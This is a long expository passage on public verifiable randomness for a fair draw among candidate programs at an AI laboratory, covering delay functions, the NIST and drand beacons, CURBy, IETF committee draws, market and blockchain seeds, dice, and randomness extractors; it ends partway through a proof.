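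With a threefold advantage and a cost of five cents a second, each dollar of reward requires another 60 seconds of delay, so a $10 reward requires ten minutes and a $100 reward requires 100 minutes. Shang and Chen also consider a case modelled on Ethereum, with a 2.5-fold advantage, hardware at $1.65 an hour and a typical reward of $50 per block. The delay would have to be 3.1 days. For a $10,000 reward it would be 629 days, which is useless on a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds.

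These figures concern learning the result early, not influencing it. An attacker that can't finish the calculation before the window closes can't use it to choose its contribution, however much it would pay. Knowing the winner early also earns nothing if every decision that depends on the result is final by the time the window closes. The 3.1 days are therefore a reason not to leave bets or trades open while a VDF is running, rather than the delay that a fair draw needs.

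Shang and Chen's extension to grinding is less reliable. They write that the delay must be longer when there are more seeds to choose from, but their formula makes it shorter. In their example, the required delay falls from 600 seconds with one seed to about 141 seconds with 1,024, because they assume that costs rise faster than the best available reward. An attacker could test only one seed, so the 600-second delay would still be necessary.

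### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could factor N or compute the order of a class group, and so take the shortcut past the delay. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan note in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* that existing VDFs rest on algebraic assumptions that such a machine would break. A fixed N is more exposed because an attacker could factor it once and use the shortcut in every later draw. If each draw used a new, unpredictable class group, the attacker would have to find its order before the window closed.

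Hash functions resist quantum computers much better, but Guan and colleagues prove that nobody can build a VDF from a hash function alone by using it as a black box, that is, by only feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Their result does not rule out using general-purpose proofs about the hash function's program. Boneh and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof took over 100,000 times as much work as the calculation being proved.

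A laboratory that makes only a few draws a year does not need a short proof. It can use a plain chain of hashes and publish 1,000 intermediate values, and the auditor can check the segments between them in parallel on processors rented for a few minutes. This method needs no trusted setup and no group of unknown order.

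## Public randomness beacons

A laboratory that has published its list of candidates needs a random value that appears later and that it cannot influence. Beacons supply such values. Michael Rabin proposed them in 1983, and *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão et al., 2019) describes two versions of his idea. In the simple version, the beacon regularly broadcasts a signed, timestamped number, which people can use to sign a contract remotely. In the other, it publishes a set of public keys and later reveals the private key for only one of them.

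According to *Breeding unicorns*, the main purpose of a beacon is to let people who distrust each other agree on the same number. That number need not be any better than one a user's own computer can make. Because it is public, nobody should use it as a password or a secret key.

### The NIST beacon

NIST started a prototype beacon in September 2013, after the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that a public source of randomness could help audit voting machines. It publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, in a message called a pulse. Since 2018 it has used the format that Kelsey and colleagues describe, which has 21 fields:

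| Part of the pulse | Fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 8 | Web address, format version, algorithms, interval, certificate, chain number, pulse number and timestamp |
| Local random value | 1 | Hash of the output of at least two random number generators |
| External value | 3 | Source, status and hash of a value that NIST occasionally takes from outside |
| Past outputs | 5 | Output values of the previous pulse and of the first pulse in that pulse's hour, day, month and year |
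| Advance commitment | 1 | Hash of the next pulse's local random value |
| Status | 1 | Flags for events such as a gap in the chain |
| Signature | 1 | NIST's signature on everything above |
| Output value | 1 | Hash of everything above, including the signature |

A draw should use the output value, which the operator can't simply choose because it is a hash of the whole pulse. A dishonest operator can set the local random value to anything it likes. Kelsey and colleagues recommend using the local random value only to combine several beacons, which is also why the operator commits to it in advance.

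The past outputs link the pulses into a hash chain. If NIST changed an old pulse, that pulse's output value and every later pulse would also change. Anyone who had saved a later pulse could prove the change, because the saved pulse carries NIST's signature. With a simple chain, an auditor had to check every pulse between the old one and the saved one, which meant more than two million for 2013 to 2018. With links to the first pulse of each hour, day, month and year, an auditor can connect any two pulses 50 years apart by checking fewer than 200.

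The format also lets users detect when an operator replaces a local value after committing to it. After a crash, the operator may declare the committed value lost, but must flag this in the pulse. If the operator gives two users different pulses for the same minute, they can prove it by comparing the signatures.

These checks depend on someone having kept a copy. Someone who stole the signing key and controlled the database could replace the chain from any point onwards, and the new chain would pass every test. Kelsey and colleagues therefore suggest storing the first pulse of each day on a reliable outside website.

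### What a dishonest operator could still do

The chain can show that a pulse has not changed since NIST published it, but not how NIST made it. Kelsey and colleagues set rules for the operator, such as using fresh output from independent generators and not producing or releasing pulses early. They call these rules promises, because outsiders generally can't check them.

A dishonest operator could ignore the generators and encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The results would look random, but the operator could work out future pulses and pass them to a friend.

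The operator could also grind the output value. Each pulse contains a commitment to the next local value, which the operator is free to choose, so it can try many values and see how each changes the current output. Kelsey and colleagues consider a signing device that makes about 2^20 signatures a minute, which allows about a million tries. Once a laboratory has published its list, the operator can work out which program each try would select, and a million tries are more than enough to find one that selects the program it wants from a list of 1,000. An operator that quickly computed a day's pulses in advance could spend the rest of the day on the next pulse and get over a billion tries.

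External values limit how far ahead the operator can work, because nobody can compute later pulses until the external value exists. But they do little to prevent grinding. If NIST inserts one an hour before the draw, an operator with a device of the same speed can still make about 60 million tries. A signing device that enforced a delay between signatures would be more effective, but outsiders would have to trust that NIST had installed it.

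An outsider might also make an honest beacon run early by sending it the wrong time. Kelsey and colleagues calculate that if the beacon checks a time server every two minutes, a malicious server could put the beacon's clock half an hour ahead within an hour. Anyone who could also read the beacon's database would then see about 30 pulses early.

NIST's beacon is therefore a good choice against a dishonest laboratory that has no accomplice at NIST. In April 2026 NIST still described the beacon as a prototype. Its project page also listed the reference for the beacon's format as a draft, although NIST had announced a final version for 2022.

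### drand and the League of Entropy

A group of organizations can run a beacon so that no single member can predict or choose its values. The League of Entropy does this with software called drand. According to the League of Entropy (2020), it launched its production network in August 2020, and its founding members include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile. Other organizations have joined since, including Automata Network as the 17th member. drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* reports that Protocol Labs later turned its drand team into a separate company, Randamu.

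The members sign each round's number with a shared key, using a threshold signature that takes any t of the n members to produce. The key is never in one place, because the members create it by distributed key generation, which extends Shamir's secret sharing.

Suppose a group has three members, any two of whom can sign. Each member picks a random straight line, whose height at zero is that member's secret. Member 1 picks 3 + 2z, member 2 picks 4 + 5z and member 3 picks 1 + z. Each member then sends every other member the height of its line at the recipient's number. Member 1 has the heights 5, 9 and 2, which add up to its share, 16. In the same way, member 2 gets 24 and member 3 gets 32.

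These shares lie on the sum of the three lines, 8 + 8z. The group's secret key is the height of this summed line at z = 0, which is 8, but nobody ever computes it. Each member also publishes disguised versions of the numbers that define its own line, so the others can check the heights they receive and work out the group's public key.

drand uses BLS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. As with the elliptic-curve VRF, the signer hashes the message to a point H and multiplies it by the secret key x, but here the result, xH, is the whole signature. To check it, the verifier uses a pairing, a function of two points that gives the same result if a multiplier moves from one point to the other. Pairing xH with the base point B therefore gives the same result as pairing H with the public key xB.

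The members can make this signature without revealing their shares. As in the VRF example, suppose that points are ordinary numbers, that only remainders after division by 101 count, and that H is 30. Member 1 multiplies 30 by its share, 16, and publishes the remainder, 76. Member 2 multiplies 30 by its share, 24, and publishes 13. A line's height at zero is twice its height at 1 minus its height at 2, so the signature is 2 × 76 − 13 = 139, which has a remainder of 38. If members 2 and 3 sign instead, they publish 13 and 51, and 3 × 13 − 2 × 51 = −63, which is equivalent to 38 because −63 + 101 = 38. Signing with the full key, 8, gives the same result, since 8 × 30 = 240 also has a remainder of 38.

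For a given public key and H, only one point passes the pairing check, so each round has only one valid signature, whichever members make it. Cloudflare calls the result the "one-and-only random output". The beacon's random value is a hash of the signature, so the members have nothing they can vary to change it. NIST's operator, by contrast, can grind because it chooses some of the fields in a pulse.

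In drand's original design, the message for each round includes the previous signature. drand's *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability of our brand new quicknet* (2023) describes quicknet, a newer network that signs only the round number and produces a value every three seconds. An auditor can therefore check any quicknet value without looking at earlier ones. People can also encrypt a message so that a future round's signature unlocks it, since they know in advance which round number the members will sign. Quicknet started in August 2023 on the same members' computers and was running in 2026, when Karamuk and colleagues tested NoCherry with it.

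### Collusion, absence and weak keys

If t members collude, they can combine their shares and compute every future value. They can't change the values, but a laboratory that learned one early could arrange its list so that the draw selected the items it wanted. An AI laboratory that draws from its own outputs should therefore not hold a share of the key, and neither should its close partners.

The beacon also stops if fewer than t members are available. With nine members and a threshold of five, any five could collude to predict a value, and the beacon would stop if five were absent. Raising the threshold to seven means seven would have to collude, but the absence of any three would then stop the beacon.

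Those three could even compute the value first, by adding one of their own partial signatures to the other six members', and then refuse to publish their parts if they dislike the result. But this doesn't get them a new draw, because the round still has only one valid signature, which any seven members can make later. A laboratory should therefore wait for the round it named, however long that takes. If its rule moved on to the next available round, the three would get another draw.

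Members can also interfere when they create the key. In simple versions of distributed key generation, a dishonest member can look at the others' public contributions and then decide whether to get itself excluded, much like the last participant in a commit-reveal draw. This can bias the public key, but it doesn't let fewer than t members steer later draws, because they would need t shares to see which values each possible key would produce. A group of t colluders could try many keys during the setup, but to rig a particular draw they would have to know its round and candidate list in advance.

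When membership changes, the group can issue new shares of the same key, so the public key does not change. Old shares still work together, so t former members who kept theirs could still predict the beacon. The laboratory therefore has to trust that not too many past members, or present ones, have colluded. It should look up the current membership and threshold before each draw and record them with the rule.

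The threshold also offers less protection against a fault in the drand software, because every member runs it and all could be affected at once. The drand project has published a post-mortem of a security problem in the control layer of version 2.0.

A large quantum computer would break the two beacons differently. It could calculate quicknet's secret key from the public key and predict every later value, but it couldn't produce a second valid signature for any round. Old draws would therefore remain checkable if someone had recorded when each list was final. The NIST beacon gets its randomness from hardware, so the computer couldn't predict its values, but it could forge the RSA signatures, which would let anyone make a false pulse with an old date. Kelsey and colleagues mention signatures that resist quantum computers as a possible later addition.

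### CURBy and traceable quantum randomness

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) is designed to verify that its values were unpredictable when the hardware produced them. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree et al., 2024) describes the system. NIST announced CURBy as a free public service when *Nature* published the paper in June 2025.

CURBy's randomness comes from a Bell test, which resembles a game between two players who can't communicate. Each player receives a random bit and answers with a bit. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. Players who settle all their answers beforehand can win at most 75% of the time, while players who measure entangled particles can win about 85%. A success rate reliably above 75% therefore shows that the answers were not all fixed in advance.

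At NIST, a laser and a crystal produce pairs of entangled photons, which travel through optical fibre to two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station randomly picks one of two angles at which to measure its photon's polarization, and the result is whether its detector registers a photon. The equipment records each result before a signal travelling at the speed of light could reveal the other station's choice. The experiment runs 250,000 trials a second for a minute, or 15 million in total, though only about 4% involve an entangled pair.

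The raw answers are far from evenly distributed. Computers at the University of Colorado check that the answers contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy, then use an extractor, a function that condenses imperfect randomness, to get 512 nearly uniform bits. The certified error, which is the bits' deviation from uniform multiplied by the probability that a run succeeds, is at most 2^−64.

Kavuri and colleagues reported 7,434 successes in 7,454 attempts over the first 40 days. Most of the failures were software errors in the timing equipment. The beacon produced an average of 186 values a day, and in normal operation 95% of values took between about 207 and 328 seconds. The experiment runs for only about 17 hours a day because the refrigerators for its detectors need time to recycle.

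"Traceable" refers to a public record of each step, which the parties keep with a system called Twine:

1. Colorado publishes the settings for its analysis and requests data.
2. NIST runs the Bell test and publishes a hash of the results.
3. Colorado checks the results and commits to using the next drand value as the extractor's seed.
4. After drand publishes that value, Colorado computes the 512 bits and publishes them.

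Each party keeps its own hash chain and includes hashes from the others' chains, so rewriting one chain would make it inconsistent with the others. The record lets an auditor confirm that Colorado fixed its method before seeing the data, and that the data existed before the seed. Peter Brown, a physicist quoted by Nature Asia (2025), said that an outsider who wanted to alter the output undetected would have to change measurement records and hash chains at several sites at once.

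The record can't prove that the data came from real photons. Kavuri and colleagues assume that the timing and recording devices work honestly and that the stations have not moved since the team measured the distance between them with a tape measure. NIST notes that a Bell test assures the people running the experiment that nobody manipulated the numbers. Outsiders still have to trust those people. A dishonest insider could submit invented data, but would not know the final bits until drand published its value.

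The design also allows the parties to be more separate than they are. Four of the five main chains run on Colorado's computers. One of those four copies in drand's values, although anyone can compare the copies with drand's signatures.

Other researchers have relaxed the requirement that some of the input already be perfectly random. *Experimental randomness amplification* describes a Bell test that turned about 5.4 billion low-quality bits into 45 million certified ones, provided the original bits' bias was below 0.75%.

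For a draw among 1,000 programs, CURBy's shared record is more useful than its quantum certificate. An ordinary hardware generator provides more than enough unpredictability if its operator is honest. The main danger is that someone will learn or influence the value before the list is final, and CURBy makes that harder by involving several organizations.

### Naming the value in advance

The laboratory has to specify the beacon, its public key and the exact round before the value appears. A day contains 28,800 quicknet rounds, so an operator that could pick the round afterwards would be almost certain to find one that selects its favourite. "The beacon value at noon" is ambiguous, because NIST, CURBy and drand's networks would all give different values.

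When users don't publish their plans beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend noon Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) as the default, preferably on the first of the month. An unusual time might suggest that someone had tried many and kept the best. But a standard time doesn't replace an independent record of the list.

In the running example, the laboratory could publish its signed list at 11:00 UTC and name the quicknet round due at noon, 1,200 rounds later. At noon, anyone can fetch the signature for that round, check it against quicknet's public key and hash it to get the random value for the draw.

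The rule for outages depends on the beacon. With quicknet, the laboratory should wait for the missing round. NIST's format requires the beacon to skip any pulse it has not released within 15 seconds of its timestamp, so waiting doesn't help. The laboratory could instead name one replacement, such as the pulse at noon the next day, and keep the old program if that one is missing too. Someone who could see the first value early and suppress it would then get one extra try. This would at most double the chance that their preferred option is selected, and the public would see that a pulse was missing.

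CURBy's values don't arrive at fixed times, so a laboratory using it would have to name a pulse by its number or by a rule such as "the first one requested after noon". The rule should also cover what happens if that run fails.

The laboratory should save the data needed to verify each draw, because the beacon may shut down before an audit. For example, drand told users of its fastnet network to move to quicknet by October 31, 2024. For a quicknet draw, the round number, signature and public key are enough to verify the value offline. For a draw from the NIST beacon, the laboratory should keep the whole pulse and its certificate. It should also ask an independent party to store a copy, because someone who stole the signing key could later create a different chain.

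## Using future public data as the seed

A laboratory can also get an outside seed without a beacon. It picks a future public fact it can't control, such as a lottery result, a closing share price or the hash of a Bitcoin block, and publishes the exact rule for turning that fact into the seed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, was choosing a committee this way about a decade before NIST started its beacon.

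### How the IETF draws a committee

Each year the IETF draws ten voting members of its nominating committee, which proposes people for the organization's leadership, from a pool of volunteers. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, sets out the method:

1. The committee's chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers, early enough for people to dispute it.
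2. The chair names the future sources and the order in which they will enter the calculation.
3. When all the results are out, anyone can write them as one string of text. The numbers from each source go from smallest to largest, with a full stop after each number and a slash after each source.
4. They add a counter to both ends of the string and hash it. The counter is 0 for the first member, 1 for the second, and so on.
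5. They treat each hash as a large number and divide it by the number of people still on the list. The remainder plus one is the position of the next member.

Eastlake's example has 25 volunteers and three invented sources. A state lottery produces 9319, the winning horses at a racetrack are 2, 5, 12, 8 and 10, and a second lottery produces 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. The string is therefore:

9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

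The first four selections are as follows:

| Selection | People left | Remainder | Member (original number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 16 | Lee (17) |
| Second | 24 | 6 | Doc (7) |
| Third | 23 | 1 | Mary (2) |
| Fourth | 22 | 13 | Charity (16) |

Charity was number 16 but is 14th among the remaining names, because Mary and Doc have gone.

The numbers have to be sorted because some websites list lottery results in the order drawn and others in numerical order. Eastlake used MD5, an old hash function. Cryptographers can now construct two files with the same MD5 hash. That doesn't help a cheat here, since nobody can choose the string, but a laboratory should use a newer function.

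There are about 2^44 ways to pick ten people from 100, and Eastlake considers 40 bits of unpredictability enough. The EuroMillions lottery, which the IETF often uses, draws five numbers from 50 and two from 12. That gives about 140 million possible results, or 27 bits, so two lotteries are enough to pick the ten people, and one is more than enough for choosing among 1,000 programs.

Eastlake recommends only three or four sources, because each additional one could be late or cancelled. The strongest source should come last. The IETF (2019) used the runs, hits and errors in a baseball game as one source. If such a game came last, a player who had seen the other results could work out whether one deliberate error would put a friend on the committee.

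### Disputed names and late changes

If the chair is still unsure whether someone is eligible when the list is due, Eastlake advises leaving the person on it. If the draw selects someone ineligible, the chair skips that person and moves to the next selection. Adding or removing a name would change the divisor, which could change every selection.

Even honest corrections must be made before the seed appears. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* points out that someone who had noticed an error could wait for the result and report the error only if they disliked the result.

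*Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019) corrected the membership of the IETF's nominating committee after the draw. It restored an Ericsson employee who was drawn sixth and passed over another who was drawn ninth, because a company may have only two members on the committee. The draw had already ranked the volunteers, so the chair did not have to choose who filled the open place.

A laboratory should not copy the rule about skipping people, because fake entries are much easier to hide in a list of hashes than in a public list of names. Skipping also lets a selected member see who would take their place before deciding whether to decline. Eastlake (2024), a draft with the same title that is meant to replace the original, adds an optional procedure for further rounds whose results stay unpredictable.

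IETF chairs have had to adjust the timing several times. The IETF (2021) moved one of its two sources so that both came after the deadline for disputing the list. Overeinder (2025) made a similar change in *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* after people objected to the dates. These changes were harmless because the new draws were still in the future.

Mishra (2026) reported in *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* publishing the final list on July 8, 2026, the date of the first lottery draw. That was acceptable because three more lotteries followed on July 10 and 11, and nobody could know the seed until the last one. According to Mishra's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026), nobody challenged the selection.

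### Share prices

In 2010, Clark and Hengartner proposed a beacon based on closing share prices. According to *ultra high frequency verifiable public randomness from tick by tick data*, they fitted a standard model of price movements to past prices and simulated many possible closing prices for the next day to estimate that a share's daily closing price supplies six to nine bits of min-entropy. They combined several shares to get more, accounting for correlations between their prices, and used an extractor to produce the output.

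The price of a single share is too predictable to seed a draw among 1,000 programs. Suppose the price has 64 equally likely values, or six bits of entropy. Before publishing its list, an operator can prepare a million versions with different salts and check which program each price would select. In about 40 versions, three or more of the 64 prices would select the operator's preferred program. Publishing one of these would raise that program's chance from 0.1% to at least 4.7%. Registering only one list doesn't prevent this, because the operator can do the search before registering. With a lottery that has 140 million possible results, the same search would raise the chance only to about 0.101%.

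More frequent prices don't necessarily solve the problem. *Emergence of Randomness in Temporally Aggregated Financial Tick Sequences* (2025) found that prices from one trade to the next are highly correlated and look random only when combined over longer periods.

Traders can also move prices. *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker* (Landis and Bonneau, 2025) estimated the cost of steering a beacon that uses a verifiable delay function and prices from the S&P 100, a group of large American companies. Because of the delay, an attacker has to work out in advance which sets of prices would give a good result, then push the market to one of them. Landis and Bonneau found that this would take billions of dollars in capital, of which the attacker would lose millions to slippage, the cost of trades that move the price against the trader.

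Without the delay, an attacker could calculate the seed as the market closed. A one-cent change in any of the 100 prices would produce a new seed, so the attacker would need only a small last-minute trade, although other people's trades could also change the seed.

### Bitcoin blocks

Bitcoin miners compete to find a block whose hash falls below a target, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. A block's hash is hard to predict, but it always starts with a long run of zeros, so a rule that used its first few digits would give the same seed every time. The rule should instead hash the block's hash again and use the result as the seed.

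A miner whose block would select a program they don't want can discard the block, but they lose the reward for finding it. In 2017 that reward was 12.5 bitcoins, or about $53,000.

Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder analysed this attack in 2015, assuming that the attacker could bribe every miner. Such an attacker would have to discard one block on average to force the result of a fair coin flip. They concluded that the method was secure enough for practical use.

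Pierrot and Wesolowski (2017), in *Malleability of the blockchain's entropy*, disagreed after studying an attacker that controls only a share *a* of the mining power. Let *p* be the probability that a block gives the result the attacker wants. With probability *a*(1 − *p*), the attacker finds the next block but discards it because it gives the wrong result, and the race starts again. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability *p*/(1 − *a*(1 − *p*)).

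An attacker with a quarter of the mining power, which the largest mining pools had at the time, can raise the chance of a desired outcome from 50% to 57%. This costs a seventh of a block reward on average, or about $7,600.

Users often wait for six more blocks before relying on a block. During that wait, the attacker can secretly build a longer chain that leaves out an honest miner's block if it gives a result the attacker doesn't want. This raises the attacker's chance of getting the desired result to about 60%, at an average cost of $53,000. An attacker that starts mining in secret a day early can reach 74%. Hashing several blocks together doesn't help, because the last one still decides the result.

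These results are for a coin flip. The table applies the simple formula, without secret chains, to one favourite among 1,000 programs.

| Share of mining power | Chance of winning a coin flip | Chance of getting the favourite | Average cost of getting the favourite (2017 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 0.11% | $5,900 |
| 25% | 57% | 0.13% | $18,000 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.20% | $53,000 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.99% | $470,000 |
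| 100% | 100% | 100% | $53 million |

A Bitcoin block is therefore a much better source of randomness for a draw among many candidates than for a choice between two. Each try uses up a real block, so to force an outcome with a 1-in-1,000 chance, even an attacker that controlled every miner would need to discard 999 blocks on average, which would halt Bitcoin for about a week.

### Dice in public

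Election officials often need a random sample of ballots to recount by hand, and some choose it by rolling dice. *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (Cordero, Wagner and Dill, 2006) describes procedures for doing this. Cordero reported in a summary of a talk on the work that some officials disliked dice because they associated them with gambling, and that technically better methods had been rejected in favor of simpler ones because of how they would look to the public.

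Later procedures use dice only for the seed. Rivest's *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (2008) proposes rolling 15 dice in public to get a 15-digit seed. A formula would turn the seed and each precinct's number into a value between 0 and 1, and for a 5% audit, officials would check the precincts with values up to 0.05. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023) describes state officials rolling 20 ten-sided dice and entering the result into Arlo, a program that picks the batches of ballots to audit. Twenty dice give 10^20 possible seeds, or about 66 bits.

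Boulder County, Colorado, used a version that requires less trust in the people rolling. According to *Procedure*, an account of the county's 2008 audit, five people each threw three ten-sided dice in private, wrote down the numbers and folded the paper. Then they unfolded the papers and combined the numbers. The folded papers worked like commitments, so an observer needed to trust only one of the five. However, three dice have only 1,000 possible results, so the other four throwers could have searched for numbers that would give the outcome they wanted for many of the fifth person's possible rolls. More dice per person would make this search useless.

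The dice had different colours, and participants always wrote down grey first, then yellow, then blue. Without a fixed order, someone could choose among as many as six seeds from one throw of three dice, and trillions from a typical throw of 20 dice.

Rolling dice suits a laboratory that can bring in witnesses its critics trust. People who weren't there have to rely on those witnesses or a recording, whereas anyone can look up a past lottery result.

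### When a rule has more than one reading

Public data often leaves room for argument about which number the rule refers to. A contributor to the Beowulf mailing list thread *public random numbers?* compared Yahoo's and Google's S&P 500 figures for early 2011. Digits differed in every column on some days, and the trading volumes differed by large factors. A website could also revise its figures later. Another message in the thread rejected election results because officials may revise the counts for a long time.

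Eastlake likewise warns against share prices, because companies merge, split their shares or have trading suspended. An exchange that used to publish volumes in thousands may start publishing them in hundreds, and then someone has to decide how to round.

Lottery results are clearer, but rules based on them can still go wrong. For the 2020 committee, the IETF (2020) specified the July 3 EuroMillions draw with the numbers "in drawn order", although Eastlake's method sorts them. The selection then used the July 7 draw (IETF, *Nomcom 2020-2021*, 2020). The chair may well have announced the new date in advance, but if both dates and both orders had been defensible after the draws, the chair could have chosen among four committees.

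Time zones can have the same effect. The US Powerball lottery draws its numbers shortly before 11 p.m. Eastern time, when it is already the next day in London. In July 2026, "the first Powerball draw on or after July 9" could have meant the draw on Wednesday, July 8, or Saturday, July 11.

A rule based on a share index might not specify the website, the time zone, the number of decimal places, whether to use corrected figures, or what to do on a holiday. With two options for each, the operator has 32 seeds to choose from and a 3% chance that at least one produces the operator's preferred selection.

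When an unforeseen ambiguity arises, Eastlake suggests that the administrator make a reasonable choice and rely on being trusted to act in good faith. An AI laboratory can't count on that trust, so it should treat the draw as failed and keep the old program. It can make failures rarer by publishing the program that will compute the winner and running it on last week's data. Anyone could then see which page the numbers come from and how the program formats them. The rule should use the first published figure, and an independent party should save a copy.

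### What a favourite is worth

Eastlake argues that anyone able to rig a government lottery would do it to win money, not to influence the IETF. That is reasonable when a committee seat is at stake, but a hidden backdoor in an AI laboratory's software could be worth more to a hostile government than a jackpot.

The Bitcoin figures give an estimate of how much more. In every row of the table, dividing the cost by the increase in the favourite's chance gives about $53 million, or 1,000 block rewards. Discarding blocks therefore pays only if the favourite is worth more than that to the attacker. If any of ten programs would suit the attacker, the threshold falls to about $5.3 million, and with 100 near-copies it falls to about $530,000. Secret chains could lower it further. The reward has halved twice since 2017 and the price of bitcoin has changed greatly, so a laboratory would need to redo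 the calculation before each draw.

No similar formula gives the price of bribing lottery staff. With several lotteries, a cheat can't learn the seed early from only one of them, but the last one drawn is still a weak point. In the IETF's 2026 draw, someone who controlled the New Zealand lottery could have seen the other three results before choosing its numbers.

A laboratory can protect against a rigged lottery by hashing the lottery result together with a drand value due an hour after the draw. Someone who rigged the lottery would then have to choose its numbers without knowing which program they would select, unless enough drand members had colluded to compute the value early.

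## Extracting fair bits from flawed sources

Dice, detector readings and share prices are hard to predict, but few are uniform. An extractor, such as the one CURBy applies to its photon measurements, turns a source like this into nearly fair bits. Its success depends on how the source is flawed, and above all on whether anyone can adapt the source to the extractor.

### Von Neumann's coin

In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951), the mathematician John von Neumann explained how to get a fair result from a biased coin. He thought it was probably easier to make two tosses independent than to make a coin land heads exactly half the time. His method is to toss the coin twice, start again if the tosses match, and take the first toss as the result if they differ.

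Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Heads then tails has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and tails then heads has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 21%. The two are equal whatever the coin's bias. Twenty tosses might come out as follows:

HH HT HH TH HH HT TT HT HH TH

Five of the ten pairs survive. Writing heads as 1 and tails as 0, they give the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

On average, 42% of this coin's pairs produce a bit, so each bit takes about 4.8 tosses and a ten-bit number takes about 48. Even a fair coin needs an average of four tosses per bit, which is why von Neumann put the method's efficiency at 25% at most. *Correlations and Bias in Deterministic Extraction* (2012) notes that applying similar ideas repeatedly gets more bits from the same tosses.

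The method fails if the tosses depend on each other. Suppose each toss from a machine differs from the one before 90% of the time. Heads and tails are equally common, and the first output bit is fair. But after a pair that ends in tails, the most likely next pair is heads then tails, so each output bit repeats the previous one about 83% of the time. A ten-bit number made from these bits is all zeros almost 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. An operator who knew how the machine behaved could exploit this by putting their preferred option in position 0.

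### Measuring the chance in a source

Few real sources have flaws as simple as a constant bias, so cryptographers prefer extractors that need only a minimum amount of unpredictability. They usually measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log2 of the probability of the source's most likely value. If a source has k bits of min-entropy, any guess at its value has at most a 2^−k chance of being correct.

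Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, averages log2(1/probability) over all the values, and the average can hide a serious weakness. Reyzin, Steinke and Wilson (2011), in *Extractors and the Leftover Hash Lemma*, illustrate this with a source that gives 0 half the time and otherwise one of many other values, all equally likely. With 2^100 other values, the source has 51 bits of Shannon entropy but only one bit of min-entropy. If a laboratory drew its seed from this source, an operator could put a favourite in the position that 0 selects, and that favourite would win at least half the draws.

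If b bits of information about a source's value leak, its average min-entropy falls by at most b bits. If an insider learns ten bits about a source with 80 bits of min-entropy, its average min-entropy is still at least 70 bits.

### The leftover hash lemma

The leftover hash lemma shows how many nearly fair bits a source can supply. It uses a family of simple hash functions and a random seed that picks one of them. The family must be universal, meaning that for any two different inputs, a randomly picked function gives both the same m-bit output with probability at most 2^−m.

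One such family computes each output bit from a random subset of the input's bits, giving 1 if the subset contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For any two different inputs, each output bit differs with probability 1/2, so all m output bits match with probability exactly 2^−m.

If the source has at least k bits of min-entropy, the lemma allows an output of m = k − 2 log2(1/ε) bits, and the probability of any event then differs from its fair value by at most ε/2. With 80 bits of min-entropy and ε set to 2^−20, the output has 40 bits and the difference is at most about one in two million. That is more than enough for a draw among 1,000 candidates, since any candidate's chance can rise only from 0.1% to about 0.10005%.

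The proof bounds the probability of a collision, in which two independent samples from the source give the same output when hashed with the same function. This happens if the samples are identical, which has a probability of at most 2^−80, or if the function maps two different samples to the same output, which has a probability of at most 2^−40. Perfectly uniform 40-bit outputs would collide with a probability of 2^−40, the lowest possible. The hashed source's collision probability exceeds that minimum by at most one part in 2^40, so its outputs must be nearly uniform. The bound on the error is proportional to the square root of this excess, so each extra bit of accuracy requires two more bits of min-entropy.

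The extractor needs a random seed independent of the source, because no single fixed function can replace the whole family. Any function with a one-bit output gives the same answer for at least half of all n-bit inputs. A source that picks uniformly from those inputs has at least n − 1 bits of min-entropy, but the function always outputs the same bit.

An extractor's seed can be public and reusable, so needing one is less circular than it looks. The output stays close to uniform even for people who know the seed. A laboratory could roll dice once, publish the result as its extractor seed and apply it to a different source every year. Everyone would know the old dice rolls, so they would be useless as the seed of a draw, but they could still correct the flaws in a later source.

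However, nobody who knows the extractor's seed must be allowed to influence the source. Otherwise, an insider could pick an input whose hash selects their preferred outcome. CURBy therefore collects its data first and takes the extractor's seed from a later drand value.

Some computer programs avoid the problem by running with every possible short seed and taking the majority answer. Beigi, Etesami and Gohari say in *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2014) that this doesn't work for one-off uses such as cryptography. It doesn't work for a draw either, because different seeds select different candidates and none of them is the correct answer. Letting the operator pick among them would be grinding.

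### When someone influences every toss

Santha and Vazirani studied a source whose bias is never large but can change from one toss to the next. Beigi and colleagues describe an adversary with two coins, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time and one that lands heads one-third. Before each toss, the adversary looks at the results so far and chooses a coin.

Von Neumann's method makes this source more biased. An adversary who wants heads uses the heads-biased coin for the first toss of each pair and the tails-biased coin for the second. Heads then tails has probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, while tails then heads has probability 1/9. The method therefore outputs heads 80% of the time, although each coin favors one side only 2/3 of the time.

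Santha and Vazirani proved that no fixed rule can do better than simply using the first toss. *No Deterministic Extraction from Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2012) gives a short proof, which works as follows for these two coins:

1. Take any rule that turns n tosses into one bit. It gives the same answer for at least half of the 2^n possible sequences.
2. Choose exactly half of the sequences, all with that answer, and call them S.
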